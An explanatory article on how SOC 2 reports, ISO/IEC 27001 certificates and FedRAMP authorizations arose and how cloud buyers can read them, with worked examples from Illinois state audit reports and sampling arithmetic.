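# SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP as trust signals in cloud procurement, and whether AI safety can be certified the same way

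## Why cloud buyers came to rely on outside security reviews

SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP each involve an outside reviewer examining how a cloud provider protects its customers' data. SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a company that meets it can obtain a certificate. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's program for vetting the cloud services its agencies use. AI companies now show the same documents to their customers, along with newer certificates for AI. Whether a reviewer could certify the safety of an AI system in a similar way is an open question.

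### The buyer's problem

A cloud customer keeps its records or runs its software on machines that someone else owns. The provider knows who can enter the data centre, how quickly staff fix security flaws, and whether anyone removed last month's leavers from the access list, but the customer doesn't, and it may learn of a weakness only after a breach. The Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) pointed out that a company that hands a task to a contractor is still accountable for it to its board, shareholders and regulators.

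In theory, customers could send their own auditors to inspect a cloud provider. But the Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010) notes that a provider with many customers would constantly have auditors on its premises, interrupting its staff. By late 2008, more than a million businesses were using Google Apps, Google's office software. For security reasons, businesses could not audit Google's data centres until 2012, according to ITPro's *Google Apps for Business gets ISO 27001 certification*.

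Customers could also ask providers about their security. Providers published lists of their safeguards and answers to common questions, but they had no agreed criteria for what a good description contains or for judging whether a safeguard works. Their answers were hard to compare, and no independent person had checked them. An outside review addresses both problems because one reviewer inspects the provider and every customer reads the findings. However, the customer no longer chooses the inspector or the questions.

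### The terms

A control is a specific safeguard or procedure, such as removing a departing employee's access within one day. The scope of a review is the set of services, sites and systems it covers. According to Microsoft's *Windows Azure Achieves IS0 27001 Certification from the British Standards Institute*, the first ISO 27001 certificate for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, covered computing, storage and virtual networks. It left out the database service, SQL Azure, which Microsoft meant to add later. A customer could therefore buy from a certified provider and still keep its data in a service the certificate did not cover.

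An attestation is an independent accountant's signed opinion on a company's statement about its own controls. In SOC 2, for example, management states in writing that its controls work. Certification is a certification body's decision that an organisation or product meets a published standard, as when Ernst & Young CertifyPoint certified Google Apps against ISO 27001 in 2012. Accreditation is official approval of the reviewer. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited CertifyPoint, which is evidence of CertifyPoint's competence but not direct evidence of Google's security.

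Authorization is a government decision. A FedRAMP authorization, called "FedRAMP Certification" since May 2026, is FedRAMP's approval of a cloud service's security package. An agency that wants to use the service must also issue its own authorization to operate (ATO), a decision to accept the risk. People easily confuse the two. Route Fifty's *Amazon gets FedRAMP OK for cloud services* (2013) carries an editor's note explaining that Amazon's ATO came from the Department of Health and Human Services, not the FedRAMP office.

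### How an accounting standard became a sales document

SOC 2 grew out of a 1992 standard for financial audits, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70). When a health insurer, for example, pays another firm to process its claims, the cost of those claims ends up in the insurer's accounts, so the insurer's auditor needs evidence that the processor gets the figures right. Under SAS 70, the processor could hire one accountant to examine its controls over those figures and give the report to all its customers' auditors. A Type 1 report covered the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covered whether they had worked and listed the accountant's tests and results.

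Data centres and cloud companies soon found that a SAS 70 report also reassured prospective customers, whose first worry was security. *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, recounts that some large companies posted their reports online as a "seal of approval". In November 2008 David Girouard, president of Google Enterprise, told a conference that Google Apps had "SAS 70 Type II certification", according to InternetNews' *Google Apps Gain Some Enterprise Cred* (2008). A year later AWS (2009), Amazon's cloud business, announced its own audit and wrote that SAS 70 "certifies" an in-depth examination of controls. The Journal of Accountancy reminded its readers that no SAS 70 certification existed.

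The wrong word was a smaller problem than what the audit covered. SAS 70 dealt with controls that affect a customer's financial statements, and a thief can copy a database without changing any figure in the accounts. The standard also had no list of controls, so the provider's management chose what the accountant would examine and could miss something critical. Cloudscaling's *Why Amazon's SAS70 Is Bogus* said that such an audit could prove anything from taking out the garbage to turning on the lights, and that Amazon was reluctant to give details of what its own had covered. In 2010, Jay Heiser of the research firm Gartner complained that customers bore the burden of making sure the right controls were in the audit (Enterprise Systems Journal, 2010).

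Mark Estberg, who ran compliance for Microsoft's cloud infrastructure, called SAS 70 imperfect in *Cloud Compliance*, but among the best ways a provider then had to tell customers about its security. That seems fair up to a point. Some providers did include security controls in their SAS 70 reports, and customers could see how the accountant had tested them if they read a Type 2 report and not only the press release.

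The AICPA said it had never meant SAS 70 for anything beyond financial reporting. In April 2010 it issued a successor, SSAE 16, for reports on financial controls, which it now called SOC 1. It wrote a separate guide for a security report, SOC 2. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant judges the provider's controls against published criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management still decides which of the five categories and which services the report covers. The AICPA restricted SOC 2 reports to informed readers and created a shorter version, SOC 3, for public display. Accountants also saw a commercial opportunity. "Audit firms will be all over this," Erik Asgeirsson, head of the AICPA affiliate CPA2Biz, said in Accounting Today's *AICPA Offers Guidance on Next Generation of SAS 70*.

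The AICPA's publications point to 2011 as the first year of SOC 2, though histories disagree. In August 2010 its journal described the SOC 2 guide as still in preparation. The AICPA newsletter *In Our Opinion…* (2011) said the guide would be out in June 2011, and by July the Journal of Accountancy was treating it as published. *The History of SOC 2 Reports* (Harvey, 2016) gives 2009, apparently dating SOC 2 from its criteria, which are older than the report.

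### ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

ISO/IEC 27001 originated in Britain and was about security from the start. In 1992, the UK trade department and a group of large companies set up a working party, whose work was published in February 1995 as the British standard BS 7799. O'Reilly's *ISO 27001* describes that first version as a code of practice: a firm could follow it and invite an inspector, but could not obtain a formal certificate. From April 1997, a scheme called c:cure partly filled this gap. Firms were later certified against a second part of the standard, BS 7799-2, which ISO/IEC 27001 replaced in 2005. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on SAS 70 and Other Standards* (2006) describes the changeover while the British certificate was being phased out. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a company's system for managing security, meaning its routine for identifying risks, choosing controls and checking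 them.

In the United States, each federal agency assessed cloud services for itself. One assessment took six to 18 months, according to Perkins Coie's *OMB Launches FedRAMP Initiative to Increase Efficiency in Cloud*, and the next agency that wanted the same service had to start again. Meanwhile, the government was pushing agencies towards the cloud. A December 2010 reform plan set deadlines for "cloud-first" strategies, according to Government Technology's *Consistent Federal IT Rules May Ease State and Local Cloud Adoption*.

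Steven VanRoekel, the federal chief information officer, established FedRAMP on 8 December 2011 with the memorandum *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011). The official announcement, *OMB Releases FedRAMP Policy Memo*, described the principle as "do once, use many times". Under the memorandum's rules, an accredited assessor examined a service against a common set of federal controls, and the evidence went into a repository open to all agencies. A Joint Authorization Board of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration could grant a provisional authorization, which agencies could use as a basis for their own. Each agency still legally had to make its own decision, as Susie Adams of Microsoft Federal stressed to customers in 2013.

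VanRoekel's memorandum, which a new policy replaced in July 2024, told agencies to use FedRAMP for all their cloud services and gave services already in use two years to comply. Unlike in the private schemes, the buyer wrote the rules and could refuse to buy from anyone who ignored them. Agencies also reuse FedRAMP reviews. The program's public marketplace now shows 107 agency authorizations on a single AWS listing that dates from May 2013.

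### What the first providers announced

The big providers collected these documents within about five years. According to Estberg, Microsoft's infrastructure group obtained both a SAS 70 report and an ISO 27001 certificate in 2008. Google's security director, Feigenbaum, announced the company's SAS 70 Type II audit on 4 November 2008 (*SAS 70 Type II for Google Apps*, 2008). Amazon's first such audit came on 11 November 2009, after those of Rackspace, OpSource and Salesforce (SiliconANGLE, *AWS Goes Global & Gets Thumbs Up from Auditors*, 2009). Amazon added ISO 27001 for its infrastructure and services in all regions on 16 November 2010 (Amazon, *Independent audit verifies that AWS meets detailed standards for security best practices*, 2010). Google Apps followed on 28 May 2012.

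Government approval took longer. Microsoft's infrastructure received its first federal authorization to operate (ATO) in 2010, before FedRAMP existed. Amazon (2013) announced on 21 May 2013 that the health department had issued an ATO under FedRAMP's requirements for all its US regions, at the Moderate level. Microsoft (2013) followed on 30 September with a provisional authorization for Windows Azure from the Joint Authorization Board. Google was selling to agencies with an approval under FISMA, the 2002 security law on which FedRAMP builds. The Register's *Google Apps win ISO 27001 certification* (2012) recounts that Google and Microsoft were trading accusations in May 2012 over whose products had that approval.

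Providers clearly thought security reports and certificates helped them sell. In *Google Apps receives ISO 27001 certification*, Feigenbaum (2012) wrote that security had gone from a worry for companies considering the cloud to a major reason for moving there, but he gave no figures.

Buyers still had several documents to choose from in February 2013, when the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry coalition, recommended a SOC 2 Type 2 report for most users of cloud services, provided the accountant also applied the Alliance's own list of cloud controls, the Cloud Controls Matrix (Agcaoili and Barton, 2013, *CSA Drafts New SOC Position Paper*). The accounting standard behind SOC 2 was mature, the Alliance could update its matrix as technology changed, and the format was similar enough to SAS 70 for the market to accept it. The endorsement was hardly neutral, since AICPA staff and several audit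 firms helped to write it, and the Alliance's members included Google, Microsoft, Ernst & Young, Deloitte and PwC (*Cloud Security Alliance endorses AICPA SOC report*, Journal of Accountancy, 2013). Windows Azure was the first service to obtain the combined report, which Deloitte issued.

### Where the documents enter a purchase

A hospital group buying a cloud service for patient records may require every bidder to have a current SOC 2 Type 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate, which rules out some companies before anyone compares prices. Federal agencies had no choice, because under VanRoekel's memorandum they had to include FedRAMP's requirements in their acquisitions.

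The hospital then sends the remaining bidders a security questionnaire. It can write its own or use a standard one such as the Shared Assessments SIG, which *Cloud Security Beyond SAS 70* suggested for buyers with specific questions about controls. Bidders tend to answer by citing their audit reports, so the useful questions are those the reports don't answer.

Next, the hospital will usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report itself, because its circulation is restricted. Gartner's advice from the SAS 70 years, as Datamation relayed it, still applies. Buyers should read what the assessor wrote and check what the review covered, rather than just accept the claim that a review exists. Gartner's *Assessing the Security Risks of Cloud Computing* also told buyers not to contract with a vendor that withholds detailed security information. Reading the report closely also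 shows the hospital which security work it still has to do itself. For example, Amazon warned in a 2012 filing that its vulnerability scans left out the virtual machines customers run and did not replace customers' own checks, according to ADTmag's *AWS Cloud Security* (2012).

A report covers a period that has already ended, so the hospital's lawyers will want a clause requiring the provider to keep producing new ones. Such clauses are older than the cloud schemes. Pierce Atwood's *New Audit Standards for Privacy and Data Security Controls* noted that outsourcing contracts typically required periodic SAS 70 audits. The clause also has to name the right kind of report. When SAS 70 disappeared in 2011, SCL's *Goodbye SAS70, Hello SSAE16* asked whether contracts should name SOC 2 or SOC 3 instead. A customer who simply wrote in SSAE 16 would have kept receiving reports about financial controls.

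The review repeats after the contract is signed, usually every year. According to *Security First* (Feigenbaum, 2011), Google had an annual SAS 70 audit from 2008 and moved to the successor standard in 2011. At each renewal, the hospital needs to check that the new report starts where the old one stopped and still covers the service it uses.

The table sets the three schemes side by side, with FedRAMP as VanRoekel founded it.

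| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | FedRAMP (2011 design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | An independent accounting firm | A certification body, preferably an accredited one | The Joint Authorization Board (provisional authorization) or an agency (ATO) |
| Who pays the reviewer | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| What the reviewer examines | The provider's controls, against AICPA criteria | The provider's system for managing security | The service's controls, against a federal baseline |
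| What the buyer receives | A restricted report with an opinion; in Type 2, also tests and results | A certificate stating its scope | A shared package: security plan, assessment report, list of weaknesses still to fix, monitoring plan |

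## How to read a SOC 2 report

A provider writes much of its own SOC 2 report. Its managers describe the system, list the controls that protect it, and sign a statement, called the assertion, that the controls work. The accountant gives an opinion on both the description and the controls. In QuesTek (2026), the report of a materials-engineering company that sells design software, the auditors wrote that the company selected the criteria, stated its controls and identified its risks, while they were responsible for the opinion.

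In the 2026 podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, the AICPA's vice president for assurance, told Amato that US state law allows only licensed certified public accountants to perform SOC 2 examinations. She said a SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Auditors call this level "reasonable assurance", which is high but not a guarantee.

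Pawlicki also stressed that SOC 2 is not a certification. A certification body refuses to certify a company that fails, but a SOC 2 auditor who finds failures writes them into the report and still issues it. A provider with terrible results can therefore truthfully tell customers that it has a SOC 2 report.

Full reports rarely become public. An exception is the Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology's *Information Technology Hosting Services*, which covers July 2020 to June 2021. The department runs servers, networks and a mainframe for other state agencies, much as a cloud company does for its customers, and the state's Auditor General examined it under the AICPA's rules. Later reports are harder to get because the department argued that publication put its systems at risk, and Frank Mautino, the Auditor General, agreed to stop distributing them.

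### The criteria and the company's own controls

Auditors judge the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories. Security covers protection against unauthorized access. Availability covers whether the service runs when the provider promised it would, and processing integrity covers whether it handles data completely and correctly. Confidentiality covers information the provider has agreed to protect, such as a customer's business plans, and privacy covers personal information.

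Of the five categories a SOC 2 report can cover, only security is compulsory in practice. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026), a guide by a working auditor, treats the other four as optional. Pawlicki described any combination as possible, but the security criteria are also the shared base for the other categories, which is why accountants call them the common criteria. A hospital that needs patient records around the clock should also look for availability, because Illinois's auditors tested backups and recovery drills under that category.

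The common criteria have nine groups, CC1 to CC9. The table gives one of the Illinois department's controls for each.

| Group | Subject | A control the department listed |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment | Supervisors evaluate employees every year |
| CC2 | Communication and information | Suppliers must report security incidents to the department |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | Staff assess the risks of each agency |
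| CC4 | Monitoring activities | The chief internal auditor reports to the department's head every year |
| CC5 | Control activities | Staff choose safeguards to match the risks they have identified |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | Staff revoke the network accounts and badges of leavers |
| CC7 | System operations | Staff scan for vulnerabilities every week |
| CC8 | Change management | Major changes need approval, a test plan and a plan for undoing them |
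| CC9 | Risk mitigation | Suppliers must submit their own SOC reports |

More than half of the groups of criteria deal with how managers run the organisation, and the technical defences are in CC6 to CC8.

The criteria are broad, and Colby notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023) that the AICPA's document does not define the controls. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", features that managers and auditors may want to consider. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that a 2022 revision added points on software patches and on threats to data recovery, prompted by ransomware. The points are not a checklist, and the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) allows that some may not suit a particular company.

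Two companies can therefore earn equally clean reports with different safeguards, and one organisation's controls can change from year to year. Criterion CC6.2 requires a company to remove users' credentials once they no longer have authority to use the system. In 2020–21 the Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology met it with a procedure that had no deadline. Under the department's next report, *Information Technology Hosting Services* for 2021–22, staff had to remove access on a leaver's last working day. By 2024–25 they had until the end of the next business day, according to the Illinois Office of the Auditor General's *Department of Innovation and Technology Information Technology Hosting Services System* (2025). Leaving an account open for a week would break both later rules but not the 2020–21 one.

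A company that promises less in its controls has fewer ways to fail the auditor's tests, so the hospital should compare the two bidders' controls for each criterion before it counts exceptions.

### The opinion

The auditor's opinion usually comes near the front and takes one of four forms:

- **Unqualified**, or clean: the description is accurate, and the controls were well designed and worked, "in all material respects".
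- **Qualified**: the same, except for problems that the auditor names.
- **Adverse**: the problems are so serious and widespread that the auditor concludes the opposite.
- **Disclaimer**: the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. The AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination* includes an example in which limits on the auditor's work were the cause.

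The Illinois department had a SOC 2 report every year from 2020–21 to 2024–25, but never received a clean opinion. The 2020–21 opinion was qualified on six grounds. Three were failed controls: supervisors had skipped performance evaluations, staff had not done risk assessments, and major changes had gone live without approval or a plan for undoing them. For the other three, the department could not produce the records that the auditors needed for their tests. The following year the opinion was adverse, on 25 grounds. It was adverse again for 2022–23, according to the Illinois Office of the Auditor General's *FY23 DoIT IT Hosting GAS Digest*. The office's *FY24 DoIT IT Hosting GAS Digest* records a qualified opinion for 2023–24, and the 2024–25 opinion was also qualified.

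An auditor qualifies the opinion only for problems that seem material, so the opinion page leaves out many others. In 2020–21 the auditors checked five weeks and found that in each one, staff had left out at least one official who was supposed to get the results of vulnerability scans. The department had also skipped its annual review of mainframe accounts. Neither failure is among the six grounds for the qualification, and a buyer would find them only in the tables of tests later in the report.

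The opening paragraphs of the auditor's letter also name the service, the dates and the categories. Buyers should check these against the order form, because a clean opinion on a different product doesn't cover the one they are buying.

### The assertion and the system description

Management's assertion is short. In Amazon Web Services' *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), for example, managers confirmed "to the best of our knowledge and belief" that their controls were effective. The assertion adds little evidence, because managers are vouching for their own work, but it puts them on record.

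The system description sets out the sites, software, staff, suppliers and controls that make up the service. The AICPA has criteria for its content and was seeking comments on an update in November 2026 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). The criteria do not prescribe a format (AICPA, *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description*, 2023), so two providers' descriptions can be hard to compare.

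Auditors do check the description. Three of the 25 grounds for Illinois's adverse opinion were errors or gaps in it, including the department's failure to disclose how it would recover some servers after an outage.

Two parts of the description deserve close reading. One is the list of suppliers, or "subservice organizations". In 2020–21 the Illinois department relied on 13 outside organisations, including Microsoft for cloud hosting and Okta for managing users' identities, and the auditors examined none of them. Leaving suppliers out in this way is called the carve-out method. The provider names the services it buys and the types of control it expects its suppliers to have, but the auditor does not examine the suppliers' actual controls, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines those controls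 too. Management chooses which method to use, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

Carve-outs spare a company like Microsoft from a separate audit for every customer that builds on its cloud, but they leave the buyer to check those suppliers itself. The hospital should ask for the SOC 2 report of any supplier that will hold its data, and check that the dates and services match. It should also look at how closely the provider monitors its suppliers. In 2021–22, the Illinois department listed contracts requiring suppliers to report breaches as one of its controls, but ten of the 15 contracts the auditors read had no such clause.

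The description may also include a list of controls that the customer must operate. Illinois's auditors gave their 2020–21 opinion on the condition that customers applied theirs. For example, a cloud provider can remove its own former engineers' access, but it can't know that a nurse has left a hospital. If the hospital doesn't close the nurse's account, the account will still work even if the provider's report shows no problems. Each control on the list needs a named person at the hospital who is responsible for it.

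### The tests and their results

The tables of tests take up 40 of the 85 pages in the 2020–21 Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology report. Each row gives a criterion, the organization's control, how the auditor tested it and the result. "No deviations noted" means the auditor found no exceptions.

How much assurance "no deviations noted" gives depends on the test. Auditors can question staff, watch something happen, read a document or setting, or look for evidence in a sample of cases. For criterion CC3.1, the Illinois auditors found a published risk assessment policy on the department's website and noted no deviations. They also sampled eight agencies and asked for the risk assessments that the department was supposed to have carried out, but five did not exist. If the department had listed only the policy as its control, the report would have shown no deviations for CC3.1.

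For a few controls, the auditors could use data on every machine, so their results didn't depend on a sample. They found a non-compliant version of a security tool on 62 of 43,377 Windows computers and seven of 14 Macs. Most controls over what people do, such as approving a request or closing an account, leave records that an auditor checks case by case.

### Following one control: leavers' access

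Removing employees' access when they leave is a good control to trace because most companies have it, and a forgotten account lets a former employee, or someone with that person's password, log in.

A reader can start with criterion CC6.2. The Illinois department stated that, to meet it in 2020–21, staff began to revoke a person's access when they received a service request, or when senior managers ordered it in an emergency. The auditors sampled 27 employees and contractors who had left and looked for evidence that staff had disabled their network access. The department could not produce the records for two of them. The auditors also noted that it had no policy on how quickly access had to end.

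The auditors qualified their opinion on CC6.2 because the department could not supply a list of changes to existing users' access, not because of that exception.

Other rows help to show how bad the exception was. Staff reviewed network accounts every month and disabled those that nobody had used for 60 days, and the auditors found no exceptions in that control. It would catch a forgotten account, but not one that a leaver was still using. A separate control for mainframe accounts also passed. For building badges, which had their own control, the department could not show that it had deactivated any of the leavers' badges in the sample.

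Management's replies come at the end. The department replied to this exception that it would "review and clarify the employee offboarding process" and remind staff of the rules on service requests. The heading on that page includes the words "Not Examined", and the auditors expressed no opinion on the reply.

A buyer reading this should ask whether the two accounts were still open or only the records were missing. If the accounts were open, the buyer should ask when staff closed them, what systems they gave access to, and whether anyone logged in after the leaving date. The buyer can also reasonably ask the provider to check everyone who left in the period, not just the 27, and to say what deadline it now uses for closing accounts and how well it has met that deadline since.

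The next year's results show why the reply alone isn't enough. For 2021–22 the department promised to remove leavers' access on their last working day. Of the 30 leavers the auditors sampled, the department had no proof of removal for 17, and nine others had apparently lost their access late, leaving perhaps four with evidence of removal on time. The stricter deadline explains some of the late cases but none of the missing records. By 2024–25 the auditors found two late removals among 34 leavers.

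### What a sample can miss

Suppose a provider fails to remove access on time for 5% of leavers, and an auditor checks 25 leavers at random. Each has a 95% chance of passing the check, so the chance that all 25 pass is 0.95^25, or about 28%. In that case, the auditor would write "no deviations noted" despite the 5% failure rate.

The sample of 25 is an invented example, but the real samples in Illinois were not much larger, at 27, 30 and 34. The table shows how often a random sample would contain no failures.

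| True failure rate | Sample of 25 | Sample of 34 | Sample of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 71% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 0.2% |

An auditor would need to test 59 cases to cut the chance of missing a 5% failure rate to one in 20. A clean sample of 25 is good evidence that the control fails less than about 11% of the time, but weak evidence of any lower rate. A sample with exceptions is also imprecise. The two missing records among 27 in Illinois are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 24%, with 95% confidence.

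The chance that a clean report hides a bad control also depends on how many providers have bad controls, which the 28% calculation leaves out, so the two figures are not the same. The calculation also assumes a large number of leavers. If a company had 100 leavers and failed to remove five on time, a sample of 25 would miss all five about 23% of the time.

The bigger worry may be the list from which the auditor draws the sample. If HR's list of leavers omits contractors, no sample of any size will include one. Illinois's auditors refused to test several controls because the department could not give them a full list of cases. A buyer can ask how the auditor checked that the list was complete. The buyer can also ask for the sample size, which the Illinois tables generally give only where the auditors found a problem.

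### The dates

SOC 2 reports come in the same two types as SAS 70 reports did. A Type 1 report covers a single date. Only a Type 2 report, which covers a period, includes the kind of sampling described above. A new service has no history to test, so it may have to start with a Type 1. AWS did this with its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, according to heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications*. A buyer might accept a Type 1 from a new service if the contract requires a Type 2 by a fixed date, but an established service has less excuse for offering only a Type 1.

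A buyer can't tell from the label "Type 2" how long a period the report covers. AWS's spring 2026 reports covered a full year and 188 services, according to Amazon Web Services' *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026). QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) covers only security, for the three months from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. A company may have only three months to cover when it first needs a report, but a control that runs once a year may not run in that time.

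Even an audit covering a full year can leave controls untested. The Illinois department had procedures for dealing with failed mainframe backups, but no backup failed in 2020–21, so the auditors listed those controls as not having operated and did not test them. Buyers should look for that list, because it tends to contain the controls for rare and serious events.

Providers often cover the gap between the end of the period and the day the hospital reads the report with a "bridge letter". For example, Google's reports on financial controls cover a period that ends on 31 October, and Google issues a letter in early January to cover November and December, according to Google Cloud's *SOC 1*. The provider writes the letter without new tests by the auditor, so relying on it is reasonable for a gap of two months but much less so for ten.

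### What the auditor does not test

A SOC 2 auditor checks a company's controls but does not try to break into its systems. In Illinois, the department's own staff were responsible for the weekly vulnerability scans, and the auditors checked whether they had run them and passed on the results. A company can also list a yearly penetration test, in which hired specialists attack its systems, as one of its controls. The auditor may then confirm that the test took place, but that doesn't show whether a skilled attacker would get through. Buyers who want to know that should ask for the test results. Salesforce, for instance, lists a penetration-test summary separately from the SOC 2 report on the page for its *Qualified* service.

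The opinion also does not cover controls the company never listed, or systems outside the scope, such as a product it bought last month or a test server holding a copy of real data. The auditors do consider whether the listed controls are enough to meet the criteria, but they judge this against the company's own commitments to its customers, which can be modest.

Illinois's auditors added standard warnings about human error and people getting around controls. They also cautioned against projecting their conclusions into the future, because conditions change and staff may stop following procedures.

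All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. Pawlicki described allegations that some accountants had signed boilerplate reports without taking any part in the examination.

### SOC 3, the public summary

SOC 3, the shorter public version, leaves out the provider's internal information, according to Amazon Web Services' *SOC FAQs*. It has an auditor's opinion, management's assertion and an outline of the system, but no tables of tests and results. A reader therefore cannot see how a control was tested, what the result was, or which exceptions the auditor judged too minor to affect the opinion.

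A SOC 3 report is useful for checking scope before anyone signs a confidentiality agreement. The AWS report for October 2023 to September 2024 lists the services, regions and data-centre locations it covers, and includes all five categories except processing integrity. One AWS service, Application Recovery Controller, came into scope only on 15 August 2024, so the report covers it for about six weeks of the year. Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, is on the list, but the models are outside the controls that AWS described. According to Google Cloud's *SOC 3*, Google issues separate SOC 3 reports for some of its products, including AppSheet and BigQuery Omni, so customers of those products need to ask for the right report by name.

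## How to read an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is usually a page or two long, plus a list of sites. The certification body TÜV SÜD (2025) issued one to DIN, the German standards institute. The certificate gives DIN's address, a registration number, the activities covered and an expiry date in August 2028, three years after it took effect. It also states that an audit "has furnished proof" that DIN meets the standard, but it doesn't list what the auditors tested or found.

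### The system behind the certificate

TÜV SÜD's auditors examined DIN's information security management system (ISMS), which is its process for finding risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard, so it sets rules for how an organisation runs this process, not for how its product performs. ISO 9001, ISO's best-known standard, is the equivalent for quality.

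The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Suppose a software company worries that former employees can still log in. Under clause 4, it decides which parts of the business the ISMS covers, and under clause 5, its senior managers set a security policy and assign responsibility for it. Under clause 6, the company assesses the risk from former employees' accounts and chooses a control, such as removing access within one day. It then gives staff the training and written procedures they need (clause 7) and puts the control into practice (clause 8). Under clause 9, it measures the results, audits itself and reports to senior managers. If the internal audit finds late removals, clause 10 requires the company to fix them and deal with the cause, such as an HR department that tells IT about leavers only once a week.

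The company also decides how much risk it will accept. An auditor can object if the company ignored its own method, or if nobody with authority accepted the remaining risk, but the standard sets no minimum level of security. A ten-person start-up and a bank can therefore use the same standard, and two companies with identical certificates may protect their customers' data very differently.

### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

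Annex A of the standard is a reference list of 93 controls in four groups. The counts below come from *ISO 27001: What Changed in 2026?* (2026), a guide by the security firm Bright Defense.

| Group | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | Removing access rights, managing the use of cloud services |
| People | 8 | Background checks, security training |
| Physical | 14 | Locked areas, monitoring of premises |
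| Technological | 34 | Secure coding, deleting data that is no longer needed |

The 2013 edition had 114 controls in 14 groups. The current edition, from 2022, merged many of them and added 11, including ones for secure coding and cloud services.

A company doesn't have to adopt all 93 controls in Annex A. Clause 6.1.3 requires it to work out which controls it needs to address its risks, then compare them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any. The company then produces a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen or excluded, and why. The statement also shows whether each chosen control is in place yet, so a company can list data masking as necessary while still working on it.

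The reasons for exclusions are worth checking. A company whose staff all work from home can reasonably exclude some controls on offices, but one that sells software and excludes secure coding needs to explain who writes its code. Adopted controls can also leave details open. The Annex A control on removing access rights refers to the company's own rules and sets no deadline, so the buyer still has to ask what the company's rule is.

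Cloud providers often add two standards, ISO/IEC 27017 and ISO/IEC 27018. ISO/IEC 27017 gives advice on applying existing controls in the cloud and adds seven new ones, including keeping customers' virtual machines apart and removing a customer's data when the contract ends. ISO/IEC 27018 is for public cloud providers that process personal data on behalf of customers. Under its guidance, they should not use the data for advertising without consent, and should tell customers which subcontractors handle it. Both documents are guidance on controls, not management-system standards, so providers normally present them as extensions of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. New rules for certifiers in 2024 revised how a certificate may refer to other standards, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2024), which then coordinated the world's accreditation bodies. A buyer can check whether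 the Statement of Applicability includes the extra controls.

### The audit cycle

A first certification has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read documents such as the scope, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability to judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and check records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. For example, they might pick several employees who recently left and ask when each one lost access.

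Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. A major nonconformity, such as never having carried out an internal audit, casts doubt on whether the system can do its job at all. A minor one is a more limited lapse, such as a single late removal, though several similar lapses can add up to a major one. The certifier can't issue a certificate until the company has corrected any major nonconformities and the auditors have confirmed the corrections. For minor ones, an acceptable plan to correct them is enough. A newly certified company may therefore have known faults that it hasn't fixed.

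The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance audit, which Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2025) calls a "touch point" audit, and do a fuller audit before renewal. If they find serious problems that the company doesn't correct, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

Audit time depends mainly on headcount. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024), sets extra rules for bodies that certify information security management systems. An earlier edition started the count with everyone "doing work under the organization's control", as quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 35.3 ISO 27001 ISMS calculation of audit time* (2018). Freelancers also count if they work within the scope, according to the consultancy usd's *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*.

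Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. In an example a questioner put to European Accreditation (2024), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, a site with 50 people needs ten audit days and a company with 150 people needs 13. If the company has three offices of 50 people, calculating each office separately would give 30 days. But usd reports that the number of sites no longer matters under the 2024 edition, so the company would get 13 days for all three. The auditors have to cover seven clauses and dozens of controls in that time, so they rely on samples, as SOC 2 auditors do.

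The 2024 edition also removed a rule that had limited remote auditing to 30% of the on-site time, according to the certifier TÜV NORD. A buyer who cares about a particular building should ask whether an auditor visited it in person.

### Who stands behind the certificate

ISO writes the standard but issues no certificates (ISO, 2017). The certifier is typically a private company such as TÜV SÜD. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under an international agreement, so that a buyer in Canada can rely on a certificate accredited in Germany. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran that agreement until 1 January 2026, when a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI), took over.

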